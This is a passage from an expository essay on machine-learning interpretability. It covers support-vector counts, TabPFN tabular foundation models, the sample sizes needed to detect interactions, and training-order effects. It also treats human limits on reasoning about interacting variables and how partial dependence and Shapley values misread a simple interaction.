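where K measures the similarity between the new case x and a stored row xᵢ, and the stored rows with non-zero coefficients cᵢ are the support vectors. Steinwart (2003), in *Sparseness of Support Vector Machines*, proved how many there will be with a Gaussian kernel, a common similarity measure that falls off with distance. For the usual type of machine, the fraction of training rows that become support vectors tends to twice the Bayes risk, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier. For a least-squares variant the fraction tends to one. *Sparseness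 of Support Vector Machines* draws the practical conclusion that on a noisy problem the number of support vectors should increase linearly with the sample size.

If even the best possible classifier misjudged 5% of borrowers, a machine trained on 1,000 of them would have about 100 support vectors, and one trained on a million would have about 100,000, making its formula a thousand times longer. The two machines may still compute nearly the same function, because a well-tuned machine approaches the best possible classifier as the training set grows, and both may already be close to it. The measures of interaction strength in the previous section use only a model's outputs, so they would then give almost the same value for both machines, whereas judging complexity by the length of the formula would make the second seem far more complex.

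### When the rows become inputs

A tabular foundation model is a neural network that its developer trains in advance on many other tables. A user then gives it a table of labelled rows and a new case, and the network predicts the new case's outcome without further training. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) describes the output as an approximation to p(y | x, D), the probability of outcome y given the new case x and the whole labelled table D.

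The TabPFN family, from the company Prior Labs, shows how quickly these models have grown. The figures below come from Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). The parameter counts are for the classification model, except for TabPFN-3.5, which uses one network for both classification and regression.

| Release | Rows | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-v1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
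| TabPFN-v2 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 53 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

TabPFN-3 also handles 2,000 features if the table has no more than 100,000 rows.

For each past borrower, the bank gives such a network eight features and an outcome, so a thousand borrowers supply 9,000 numbers and a million borrowers supply nine million. The applicant adds eight more. All of these numbers are inputs to the function, and they interact in the sense defined at the start, because the effect of the applicant's income on the prediction depends on the incomes and outcomes of the borrowers in the table. The number of possible interactions therefore depends on the number of rows as well as the number of features, while in other models it depends only on the number of features.

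If the bank keeps its table fixed, however, the model is a function of only the applicant's eight features, with 28 possible pairs, as before. Prior Labs' software can work this way, processing the training rows once, storing the intermediate results, and scoring each new case against them. For TabPFN-3 and a table of a million rows, each copy of the network stores about 7 gigabytes. These stored results play the same role as the coefficients of a linear model, but they are far larger and nobody can read them. Whether the rows count as variables therefore depends on the question. A refused applicant can treat the table as fixed, but an auditor has to treat the rows as variables to work out how decisions will change when the bank adds next month's borrowers.

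TabPFN-3 processes a table in three stages. It first works down each column, encoding each value in relation to the column's overall distribution. It then works along each row, combining the borrower's features into a single vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Finally, it applies attention, which updates each vector with a weighted mixture of others, using weights the network computes from the vectors themselves. It updates the training rows using one another, and the new case using the training rows. A borrower's features therefore interact mainly in the second stage, and borrowers interact with one another in the third.

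For classification, the prediction is a weighted average of the training labels. Leaving out some detail, the formula is

p = Σ αᵢ yᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here yᵢ is the label of training row i, kᵢ is a vector representing that row, q is a vector representing the new case, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The weights αᵢ add up to one. If three past borrowers have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the second failed to repay, the predicted probability of repayment is 0.8. Prior Labs call this a soft nearest-neighbour retrieval. The full model averages several such predictions. By default, it also averages over eight versions of the table, with features and rows rearranged or transformed.

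An earlier release seems to have learned something similar without having it built in. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examined TabPFN-v2 on 49 datasets and found that, at one late layer, attention concentrates on a few training rows, with the largest weight averaging 0.925. The researchers used those weights to take a vote over the training labels and compared the result with the model's actual output. The correlation averaged 0.89, but was higher for problems with two classes (0.93) and lower for problems with ten (0.80), where later parts of the network contribute more. When the researchers replaced the attention weights at that layer with equal ones, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always guessing the most common class.

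The network may take in ten thousand rows, but only a few of them have most of the influence on a given decision, so the number of rows is less of an obstacle than it first appears. But finding those rows does not explain why they had so much influence. The same researchers tried an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier on the model's final internal representations, and it agreed with the model on only about half of the test cases. They conclude that the model uses a learned similarity that no simple distance between those representations reproduces. To explain why one past borrower mattered so much, an analyst would have to work out how the network combined that borrower's features and how the other rows affected the result.

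The demand for more rows has also shaped the models' design. The computation needed for attention among rows grows with the square of their number, so beyond a certain size, doubling the rows makes the model take about four times as long. Prior Labs says its current models reach that size at 128,000 rows. TabPFN-v2 kept a separate representation for every cell of the table, which became impractical for large tables. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) explains that a rival model, TabICL, reached 500,000 rows by compressing each row before comparing it with others, and that TabPFN-3 then adopted the same idea. The newer models therefore merge each borrower's features into one vector before they compare borrowers. Mixing the features more thoroughly in order to handle more rows probably makes it harder to tell which feature made two borrowers similar.

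### How many rows it takes to learn an interaction

More rows can also make a model more complex by making interactions detectable. The statistician Andrew Gelman estimated how much more data this takes in his post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018).

Take an experiment with n people, half of whom receive a treatment. The population consists of two equally large groups, say men and women, and half of each group is treated. Individual outcomes vary with standard deviation σ. The main effect is the average outcome of the treated minus that of the untreated. Each average comes from n/2 people, so the standard error of the difference is

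√(σ²/(n/2) + σ²/(n/2)) = 2σ/√n

The interaction is the treatment effect among men minus the treatment effect among women. This is a difference between two differences, so it uses four averages, each from only n/4 people:

√(4 · σ²/(n/4)) = 4σ/√n

The interaction therefore has twice the standard error of the main effect. Suppose it is also half as large. For example, a treatment that adds 25 points for men and 15 for women has a main effect of 20 and an interaction of 10. Relative to its standard error, the interaction is then a quarter as large as the main effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so estimating the interaction with the same relative precision as the main effect takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

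The factor of 16 is 4 × 4, where one 4 comes from arithmetic and the other from an assumption about the size of the interaction. Gelman considered other assumptions in a follow-up, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). If the treatment adds 30 points for men and 10 for women, the interaction is as large as the main effect, and four times the sample is enough. If it adds 40 for men and nothing for women, the same sample size is enough for both the main effect and the interaction. In the earlier function f = 10 + 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 6x₁x₂, the main effect of x₁ is 7 and the interaction is 6, so the interaction would need about 5.4 times as many rows. The factor also depends on how the main effect is defined. If it means the effect in one group only, the interaction's standard error is only √2 times as large as the main effect's, because the main effect is estimated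 from half of the data.

The same calculation works for higher orders. A three-way interaction is a difference between two pairwise interactions, and its standard error is 8σ/√n. If effects halve in size with each order, each step up costs another factor of 16:

| Effect | Rows needed if a main effect needs 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Main effect | 1,000 |
| Two-way interaction | 16,000 |
| Three-way interaction | 256,000 |
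| Four-way interaction | 4,096,000 |

On these assumptions, a bank with a million borrowers could estimate three-way interactions as reliably as a bank with a thousand can estimate main effects, but it still could not estimate four-way interactions that reliably. The assumptions are crude, because real effects do not halve neatly and real features rarely divide a population into equal groups.

Gelman also warns that the factor does not apply in general to estimates that use regularisation, which pulls uncertain effects towards zero. Most machine-learning methods regularise in some way. These methods mostly leave weak interactions out of the model when there are few rows, and begin to include them as rows are added. So a bigger dataset can produce a more opaque model even when the analyst changes nothing else.

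### Parameters and data that grow together

In large neural networks the effects of data and model size are especially hard to separate, because developers tend to increase both at once. Let M be the number of parameters in a language model and n the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. Training takes roughly 6Mn arithmetic operations, about six for each parameter and token. A common way to describe the model's prediction error is

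error = E + A/Mᵃ + B/nᵃ

E is the error that no model could avoid, the second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little text. A and B are constants. Using the same exponent a for both terms is a simplification, though the two exponents have been fairly close in fits to real language models.

A developer with a fixed computing budget must keep Mn constant, so every extra parameter means less text. At the best balance, increasing M by 1% lowers the second term by as much as the corresponding cut in n raises the third. This happens when A/Mᵃ equals B/nᵃ, which fixes the ratio of n to M. When the budget grows a hundredfold, the developer should therefore use ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text. A popular rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 20 billion tokens for a model with one billion parameters.

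If researchers find the bigger of these two models harder to understand, they can't tell from the comparison alone whether the parameters or the text made it so. A fair test would compare networks of the same size trained on different amounts of text, or networks of different sizes trained on the same text. Developers sometimes come close to this when they train a small model on much more text than the rule prescribes, which they do because a small model is cheap to run.

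In the TabPFN family, too, model size has not risen in step with the number of rows that users can supply. Between the first release and the second, the limit on rows rose tenfold while the number of parameters fell from 26 million to 7 million. Between TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5, the number of parameters roughly quadrupled, and the limit stayed at a million rows.

### Whether more data settles on one explanation

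Several models can predict equally well but explain the same decision differently. More rows should reduce this ambiguity, but a study large enough to detect a main effect can still miss an interaction. In Gelman's example, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. When it does detect one, the estimate is on average more than three times too large, because only an exaggerated estimate can reach statistical significance.

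The same figures show how stable an explanation is. In a study of that size, the estimated interaction has the wrong sign about 24% of the time. Two analysts who drew separate samples would disagree about its direction 37% of the time, with one reporting that the treatment works better for men and the other that it works better for women. With 16 times as many people, they would disagree about 0.5% of the time.

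Correlated features limit how much more rows help. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, the true relationship is 3x₁ + x₂, and random noise adds a variance of 1. Another model, 2x₁ + 2x₂, makes predictions that differ from the true ones by x₁ − x₂. This difference has a variance of 0.02, so the model's average squared error is only 2% higher. With 100 rows, the standard error of each coefficient is about 0.7, and an analyst could easily mistake one model for the other. With 10,000 rows, it is about 0.07, and the data clearly support the true model.

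But the rival's error remains only 2% higher at any sample size. If the bank considers that difference unimportant, it still has two acceptable models that explain decisions differently. A million more rows won't eliminate either of them, because more data only eliminates models that looked good by luck. If the two features were identical in every row, no amount of data could distinguish the models.

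A further difficulty with flexible models is that the set of candidates can grow with the data. Oates and Jensen built decision trees on 16 datasets, and a tree from part of the data was nearly as accurate as a larger tree from all of it. The analyst got a longer explanation from the extra rows, but no evidence that the shorter one was wrong. A larger sample from the same population would also leave some regions empty, and it would add few cases where the 50 small networks of Asashiba and colleagues differed from the true function.

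### Tracing a parameter back to its rows

An auditor who wants to know how training produced a parameter can trace it easily in some models, however many rows the dataset has. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier, records how often each feature value occurs with each outcome. If 300 of 1,000 defaulters were self-employed, the corresponding parameter is 0.3. With a million defaulters, the counting takes longer but the explanation is the same, and the order of the rows makes no difference.

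Neural networks adjust their weights after each small batch of rows, so the effect of a batch depends on the weights at that point. Philosophers of science have argued that this sensitivity to order is enough to make a model training-opaque, even if it has only two parameters. Thousands or millions of rows may have affected each parameter, some of them several times, and developers often don't record the order.

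Two rows are enough to show the effect in the perceptron, an early linear classifier. It starts with both weights at zero and predicts "repay" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. Whenever it fails to predict "repay" for a borrower who repaid, it adds that borrower's features to the weights. Suppose borrower A has features (2, 1), borrower B has features (1, 2), and both repaid.

| Order | Weights after the first row | Weights after the second row |
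|---|---|---|
| A, then B | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| B, then A | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

In each case the first row sets the weights, and the model then classifies the second row correctly, so more passes through the data change nothing. One version of the model gives x₁ twice as much weight as x₂, and the other does the reverse. A new applicant with features (1, −1) gets a score of +1 from the first version and −1 from the second, so whether the applicant is accepted depends on the order of two other people in the file.

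Gradual training doesn't by itself make a model opaque. Some algorithms learn row by row but reach the same model in any order, and logistic regression with standard regularisation has a single best solution that batch training approaches if it runs long enough. A developer can also record the order of the rows and the random starting weights, then rerun the training exactly. This reproduces the parameters but doesn't explain them, because an auditor still can't tell from a replay of ten million updates which rows were responsible. The number of rows does matter here, because anyone can try both orders of two rows, but ten rows have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

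Influence functions are the classic attempt to assign responsibility to individual rows. They estimate how a prediction would change if one row were missing, without training the model again. Suppose the parameters θ minimise the average loss (the measure of error that training reduces) over n rows. For a small change in the weight of row z, calculus gives the resulting shift in θ, and removing the row altogether changes the loss on a test case t by approximately

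(1/n) · ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(t) and ∇L(z) describe how the loss on the test case and the loss on the row change with each parameter. H, the Hessian, describes how the average loss curves as pairs of parameters change together. H has only 81 entries for the bank's nine-parameter model, so the calculation is easy, but it has 10¹⁸ for a network with a billion parameters, so analysts have to approximate H.

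The formula also assumes that training has reached a single, well-defined minimum. Large networks rarely reach one, so their influence scores are unreliable. Two copies of a network that start from the same weights but see the same rows in different orders can produce quite different, often uncorrelated scores. Changing the random starting weights also changes which rows appear influential. A score may therefore describe a row's effect in one training run reasonably well without showing what the row generally contributes.

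Analysts could check the scores by deleting a row and retraining, but this becomes much harder as the dataset grows. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of default for a group of n similar borrowers by averaging their outcomes. Removing one defaulter lowers the prediction by 0.9/(n − 1), which is about 0.0009 for a thousand borrowers and 0.0000009 for a million. If changing the order of the rows shifts the prediction by about 0.001, then with a thousand borrowers the effect of the missing row is about as large as this noise. With a million, an analyst would have to average more than a million training runs to make the noise as small as the effect, because the number of runs needed grows with the square of n. Unusual rows can have much larger effects, and analysts can also remove whole groups of rows, such as all borrowers from one branch. If the group is a fixed share of the data, its effect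 doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

Tracing a prediction back to the training rows requires less computation when the model takes those rows as input. Kalfon's guide for TabPFN users shows how to find the weight that each training row had in a classification, using a heart disease dataset as the example. The method reads the weights directly from the model's internal attention layer, so it requires no retraining. Users need a copy of the model on their own computer, because the version that Prior Labs hosts online does not give access to that layer. Kalfon cautions that the weights explain the model's computation and do not show that anything in a training row caused heart disease.

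A row's weight in the final vote can also differ from its influence on the prediction, because training rows affect one another's representations before the vote. A row with almost no weight may still have changed the weights of others. To find a row's full effect, the user has to delete it and run the model again. This takes one more pass through the network instead of a new training run, but testing every row in a table of a million would take a million passes. The weights don't show how the network learned to compare rows in the first place. Prior Labs trained TabPFN-3 on artificial tables before any user supplied data, and that training is as hard to trace as any other network's.

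## Inspecting a model: how many interacting variables a person can follow

An auditor who can't trace a model's parameters back to the training rows can still inspect the function that training produced. How much the auditor can understand depends partly on how many variables a person can think about together, which is only a few. This limit would help explain why high-order interactions make models hard to follow.

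### Reading interactions from a graph

Graeme Halford and three other psychologists looked for the limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). Each problem had a bar graph of invented data on an everyday topic, such as which cakes people prefer, and an incomplete description of the graph. Participants had to complete the description so that it matched the graph. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in interpreting this kind of data.

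Every variable had two values. For example, a cake could be fresh or frozen, and chocolate or carrot. In a two-way interaction, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, but more strongly for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. Each further variable changes the interaction among the earlier ones, so the interaction would be three-way if that difference between carrot and chocolate were larger for iced cakes than for plain ones.

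Each added variable also doubles the number of bars, so people might find the higher-order problems harder only because there is more to look at. To control for this, the researchers compared a three-way interaction, which has eight bars, with two separate two-way interactions of four bars each. They also compared a four-way interaction with two three-way ones, and kept the amount of text as similar as they could.

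Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions participants did no better than chance. Their confidence also fell. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press account, reports that after the four-way and five-way problems they made remarks such as "I kept losing information". The researchers concluded that four variables are about the most that people can process together. The drop from three-way to four-way interactions is the better-controlled result, because a five-way graph needs 32 bars and the amount of material may have contributed to the failure on those problems.

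People who reach the limit don't necessarily notice. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford warns that an overloaded worker may simplify the task by ignoring some of the variables. He thinks this is most likely under time pressure or when circumstances combine in unusual ways. An auditor who did the same would confidently describe a simpler model than the one in use.

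### Relations are harder than items

The experiment grew out of a theory that Halford, Wilson and Phillips presented in 1998 in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*. They argued that human reasoning is limited by how many variables a person can relate to one another at once, not by how many items the person can store. They called this number relational complexity. One of their examples is choosing a restaurant. The choice may depend on how much money someone has. It may also depend on the importance of the occasion, but more for people with plenty of money than for people with little. Hunger may make people extravagant, but only if they are not really poor. Each factor that modifies the others is one more variable to consider at the same time.

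The difficulty of a task depends on its hardest single step. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but each one is easy. The sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" has only nine words, but a reader has to consider all the nouns and verbs together to work out who saw, met and slept.

Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, varied the number of related variables and the number of steps separately. They gave 215 students a four-by-four grid in which each of four shapes can appear only once per row and column. The students had up to 12 seconds to work out which shape belonged in a marked cell. They had to look along one row or column in the easiest puzzles and combine several in the hardest.

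| Variables to relate at once | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 96% | 4.4 seconds |
| Three | 90% | 7.2 seconds |
| Four | 60% | 9.8 seconds |

The students took 8.4 seconds on average for puzzles with two steps and 5.9 for puzzles with one, but the extra step had no significant effect on accuracy. This is what the theory predicts, though the time limit probably exaggerated the drop at four variables. In another of Du and Sun's experiments, 220 students put letters in order from clues such as "B is less than G", with no time limit. The average score was 9.7 out of 10 with three letters and 9.5 with four, but the problems with four letters took 63% longer. With enough time, people can apparently avoid most of the loss in accuracy.

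Memory research gives some independent support to the idea that relations, more than individual items, limit how much a person can follow. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) asked people to remember lists of words and then tested them on one word from the list. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but mostly by choosing another word from the same list, and very rarely by choosing a word that had not been on it. They remembered the words but lost track of which belonged where. Similarly, someone reading a loan model could remember that income, age and debts all matter but forget which combination of them leads to a refusal.

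The specific limit of four is less certain than the general idea that people can follow only a few interacting variables. *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the central memory store of young adults at three to five meaningful items, but *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) describes a continuing debate between models with four units and models with seven. Capacity also differs between people. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* (Hansell, Halford and colleagues, 2015) reports a correlation of 0.65 between relational reasoning and IQ in 787 twins and siblings. Academics who are used to reading such graphs are probably near the upper end, and a refused loan applicant may be able to follow fewer variables.

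Halford and colleagues count the outcome as a variable, so three factors that jointly determine a choice of restaurant form a relation among four variables. By that count, a four-way interaction in the cake experiment had five variables. The descriptions avoided the fifth by treating the difference between two bars as a single preference. For a loan model, the limit is therefore about three or four features acting jointly on the output.

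### Two ways round the limit

People regularly solve problems with far more than four variables. One way is to split a task into steps that each involve only a few variables, which psychologists call segmentation. For example, if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Holding all the relations in mind at once is frustrating, but they can be worked through one at a time. Five days before Friday is Sunday, so the day before yesterday was Sunday, today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. Halford and colleagues observe that people feel the load most when they plan the steps, because they have to relate several elements before they can see where to divide the problem.

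Segmentation, or splitting a problem into steps, lets a person work out a model's answer without considering all its variables at once. A loan officer can follow a decision tree through six questions, one at a time, and learn why an applicant was refused. To find out whether a higher income would have changed the result, the officer has to go back and follow another branch, which may involve different features. Each path is easy to follow, but to compare paths the officer has to consider together the variables that the steps had separated.

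The other way is to combine several variables into one concept, which is called conceptual chunking. *Planning Following Stroke* (Andrews, Halford and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of velocity, which relates distance and time. A driver can treat velocity as a single quantity, the position of a needle on a dial, but can't tell from the needle alone how velocity would change if the same distance took longer. Bankers similarly combine debts and income into a debt-to-income ratio. The ratio is easier to think about than the pair, but an applicant with a ratio of 0.4 can't tell from it how much an extra thousand of income would help. The ratio is also misleading if the model uses income in some other way.

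These shortcuts can make an interaction of very high order easy to follow. If the earlier odd-number rule applied to a row of thirty switches instead of three, it would be an interaction of order thirty. A child could still work it out by moving along the row, keeping "odd" or "even" in mind and changing it at each switch that is on. Each step relates only the running result and the next switch.

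The order of an interaction therefore limits understanding only when the reader can't break the interaction up. *How many variables can humans process?* used graphs of interactions because all the variables in such a problem need to be considered together. If the experiment had included the odd-number rule for five switches, drawn as 32 bars, participants who didn't know the rule might well have seen only a jumble of high and low bars. A person who inspects a trained model is often in the same position, because the learning algorithm supplies parameters without indicating whether a short rule would reproduce them.

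### From graphs to models

The cake experiment applies only partly to models, because reading a model should be easier in some respects than reading the experiment's graphs. An auditor has paper, software and perhaps several weeks, and can test the model on chosen cases. An experienced underwriter also has ready-made concepts, such as the debt-to-income ratio. The experiment used invented data to prevent people from relying on such concepts.

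In other respects, inspecting a model should be harder. The graphs used variables with two values, whereas income and age have many, and their joint effect can have an irregular shape. The experimenters also showed participants the entire function, with one bar for each combination of values. This would take 256 bars with eight yes-or-no features and over a billion with thirty. Layout matters too. Undergraduates make systematic errors even with graphs of two interacting variables and an outcome, and they do worse with line graphs than with bar graphs.

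Four interacting variables is therefore best understood as a rough limit on what someone can take in at one look, not on what an inspector can establish by patient work. But the experiment undermines the common hope that publishing a model in full is enough to make it understood, since experts did no better than chance on the five-way graphs even though all the information was visible.

### What happens when people read models

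Experiments with actual models test a more practical skill. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can use its parameters to work out the prediction for an input in reasonable time. This is close to Selbst and Barocas's test of understanding.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a series of preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some saw how the model worked, and others saw only its inputs and predictions. The models were functionally identical, so any difference in how people responded came from the presentation.

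People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at simulating its predictions. This suggests that interactions aren't the only source of difficulty, because a linear model has none. Many readers would also have trouble with the bank's model, even though it looks simple, with eight features and nine numbers.

However, participants did not follow the clear, small model more closely when doing so would have helped them. When a model made a sizeable mistake, people who could see how it worked were worse at noticing and correcting the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the cause was probably information overload. If so, people who can simulate a model may still miss an absurd answer because they are busy checking the arithmetic.

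Other experiments have varied the complexity of explanations written as decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) found that more complex explanations took people longer to use and left them less satisfied, but had little effect on accuracy. As in the untimed letter puzzles, people coped with difficulty by slowing down. These explanations were short enough to work through, so the result gives little reason to expect people to stay as accurate with thousands of rules.

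New concepts slowed readers most. Suppose the condition "feverish and coughing" appears in several rules. A designer can write it out each time or define a term for it, such as "flu-like". In the 2018 experiments, defining a term consistently slowed readers, contrary to the natural expectation, set out in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), that it would save time by shortening the rules. Writing the condition out saved readers more time than removing a whole concept from the explanation.

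Chunking depends on practice. A baker who thinks of creaming butter, sugar and egg as one step has done it many times, whereas someone who reads a set of rules once has to learn each new term before it can help. Defined terms may well help an auditor who works with the same model for months, but they are of little use to an applicant who reads one explanation of one refusal.

Neither set of experiments isolates the effect of interactions. A rule such as "if feverish and coughing, give drug A" makes two features interact, so longer rules involve higher-order interactions, but they also contain more words. The apartment experiments varied the number of features in models without interactions. A direct test of the thesis would compare how well people simulate two models with the same features and the same number of terms, only one of which contains interactions.

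### Opacity without interactions

The best-known example of an opaque model in this literature has no interactions between variables. Burrell's article on three forms of opacity describes a spam filter that assigns a weight to each of 1,899 words, adds up the weights of the words in an email, and compares the total with a threshold. Anyone can look up the weight of a single word, but the filter as a whole is hard to follow. If an email contains 200 of the words, its classification depends on the sum of 200 weights, and there may be no short list of words that decided it.

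One philosophical argument, generalising from cases like this, is that size alone is enough to make a model inference-opaque. Its test is to take a model that everyone finds transparent, add one property, and see whether the model becomes opaque. Naive Bayes, the classifier based on simple counts, is transparent when small and treats its features separately. Suppose it judges film reviews. If a short review has four positive words and two negative ones, "these four outweigh those two" is a reasonable explanation. As reviews get longer, the explanation eventually involves more words than anyone can hold in mind, even though the words never interact.

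The same test gives a different result for other properties. A rule that outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for blue cylinders and red boxes, is still clear, even though it depends entirely on an interaction, like the earlier exactly-one rule. The argument ends with the bold hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque. If this is true, interactions are neither necessary nor sufficient for opacity.

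The hypothesis is plausible, but "size" in this argument usually means the number of parameters, which is the wrong thing to count. Having many parameters doesn't necessarily make a model opaque. The earlier polynomial has 1,001 coefficients and can be shown on a single graph. The film reviews are difficult because so many words contribute to the output, which shows that a large number of influential features can make a model opaque even without interactions.

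The spam filter is arguably only partly opaque. Zerilli, a philosopher, calls a model fathomable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, and intelligible if a person can inspect it, even piece by piece. On his account, a linear model with very many features is intelligible but not fathomable. Burrell's filter fits this description well, since a person can't take in its 1,899 weights at a glance but can check what it does with a particular word.

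Critics object that Zerilli is wrong to tie intelligibility to linearity. A program that reports "confident" when a probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2 is not linear, but it is easy to understand. They add that any neural network can in principle be rewritten as a decision tree, so it is odd to call networks unintelligible and trees intelligible.

The distinction works better if "additive" replaces "linear". The rule about confidence has one input, so it is additive, and a single graph shows it completely. The rule about cylinders and boxes is not additive, but it is small enough to be fathomable, and by Zerilli's definitions anything fathomable is also intelligible. The objection about trees no longer holds either, because a tree with thousands of interacting branches is not additive. Understanding a model too large to survey depends on whether a reader can understand its parts separately,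 and interactions can prevent this.

### What interactions add

In an additive spam filter with yes-or-no features, one number describes the effect of the word "guarantee". If the features interact, describing that effect can take many more numbers. The table gives the maximum number of coefficients needed to describe one feature's effect.

| Interactions in the model | Loan model with 8 yes-or-no features | Spam filter with 1,899 words |
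|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Pairs | 8 | 1,899 |
| Pairs and triples | 29 | 1,802,152 |
| All orders | 128 | a number with 572 digits |

In the first row, an additive model with 1,899 features has more effects to read than one with eight, but each effect takes no longer to describe. When features interact, adding more of them can make every existing feature harder to understand.

If words interact only in pairs, the effect of "guarantee" is a basic weight plus a separate adjustment for each other word present. The reader can take these adjustments one at a time, even if there are many. With triples, the adjustment for "free" depends on whether "offer" is present, so the reader has to think about three words and the output together. This is close to the limit that Halford's work suggests. Adding interactions makes the model longer to read, but the reader has to keep more in mind at once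 only when each interaction involves more words.

Interactions also make the work harder to divide among people. Suppose ten auditors split the 1,899 words equally. If the filter is additive, each can examine about 190 weights, and what one auditor finds about a word remains true whatever the others find. If any two words can interact, there are 1,802,151 pairs, and about 90% of them combine words from two auditors' lists. More auditors could get through the pairs faster, but none could describe a word's effect from their own list alone.

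A reader can still divide a model with interactions by cases instead of by features. Each path through a decision tree is a complete rule for the cases it covers, so a reader can understand it without reading the other paths. This works well when there are few paths or when the reader cares about only one applicant. Someone who has to judge the whole model may have too many cases to follow.

The weights in an additive model are easy to read, but correlation between features can make them hard to judge separately, even though the model contains no interactions. Suppose "credit" and "card" almost always appear together in emails. A filter that gives them weights of 5 and −3 adds 2 to the score when both are present, as does a filter that gives each a weight of 1. An auditor who saw only the −3 might conclude that the filter treats "card" as a sign of an honest email. That is true of emails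 that contain "card" without "credit", but such emails are rare, and the −3 makes little sense without the weight on "credit".

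## Explaining a prediction when variables interact

A person who can't follow a whole model can ask for a summary of it. Two common summaries take the features one at a time. Partial dependence draws a curve for each feature, and Shapley values divide a single prediction among the features. Both work well for an additive model, in which each feature has an effect of its own to report. They work less well for this small model, which has a strong interaction:

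f = (x₁ − 0.5)(4x₂ − 1)

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **x₁ = 0** | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| **x₁ = 1** | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The two features are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the mean output is 0. Raising x₁ lowers the output by 1 when x₂ is 0 and raises it by 3 when x₂ is 1. The interaction strength is 80%.

### Partial dependence

To compute the partial dependence on income, a bank takes a table of, say, 1,000 borrowers and sets everyone's income to 20,000, leaving the other variables unchanged. It runs the model on the altered rows and averages the outputs. It then does the same for 21,000, 22,000 and so on, and plots the averages against income. With 50 levels of income, this takes 50,000 runs of the model.

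In the small example, setting x₁ to 0 gives outputs of 0.5 and −1.5, which average −0.5. Setting it to 1 gives −0.5 and 1.5, which average 0.5, so the curve rises by 1. This is the correct average of the two effects, −1 and 3, but no case has an effect of 1, and in half of all cases the effect is negative. The curve for x₂ is more misleading. Switching x₂ from 0 to 1 always changes the output by 2, upwards when x₁ is 1 and downwards when x₁ is 0. But both averages are 0, so the curve is flat, and a reader would conclude that the model ignores x₂.

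*Beyond Additive Decompositions* (Liu and Hiabu, 2026) states the general rule that a feature's partial dependence equals the constant plus its main effect, and contains no information about interactions. The bank can recover some of this information by varying two features together and plotting a surface. With 50 levels of each feature, that takes 2.5 million runs for each of the bank's 28 pairs, and the surfaces still miss interactions among three or more features. The bank could also skip the averaging and draw a separate curve for each borrower. In the example, some curves for x₁ would rise and others would fall, which would reveal an interaction but not which other feature is involved.

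Partial dependence curves can describe an interaction if the reader knows its form. Suppose a model multiplies one positive factor per feature, as when a price is floor area times a rate per square metre. Liu and Hiabu show that each curve has exactly the shape of its factor, so multiplying the curves together recovers the model, up to a constant. The small example is also a product, but its curve for x₂ is flat because its first factor averages zero, which a positive factor cannot do.

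### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In a model, the features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between one prediction and the mean output. The calculation has three steps:

1. For any group of features, called a coalition, find the average output when those features have the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in the population.
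2. Start with no features and add them one at a time, recording how much the average changes each time.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of the features, and average the changes for each feature.

When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the output is −0.5. The average output is 0 when no features are known, 0.5 when only x₁ is known, and 0 when only x₂ is known.

| Order | Change from adding x₁ | Change from adding x₂ |
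|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | +0.5 | −1 |
| x₂, then x₁ | −0.5 | 0 |
| **Shapley value** | **0** | **−0.5** |

The Shapley values correctly add up to −0.5, the difference between this output and the mean. But the Shapley value of x₁ is zero, even though switching x₁ to 0 would raise the output from −0.5 to 0.5. If the bank approved everyone with a score above zero, this change alone would reverse the refusal.

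The functional decomposition shows where the effect went. Liu and Hiabu give the Shapley value of feature k as

φₖ = (main effect of k) + ½ (sum of its pair interactions) + ⅓ (sum of its triple interactions) + …

In this case, the main effect of x₁ is 0.5 and its interaction with x₂ is −1. The Shapley value of x₁ includes half of that interaction, −0.5, which cancels the main effect. Liu and Hiabu therefore warn that a Shapley value of zero doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant.

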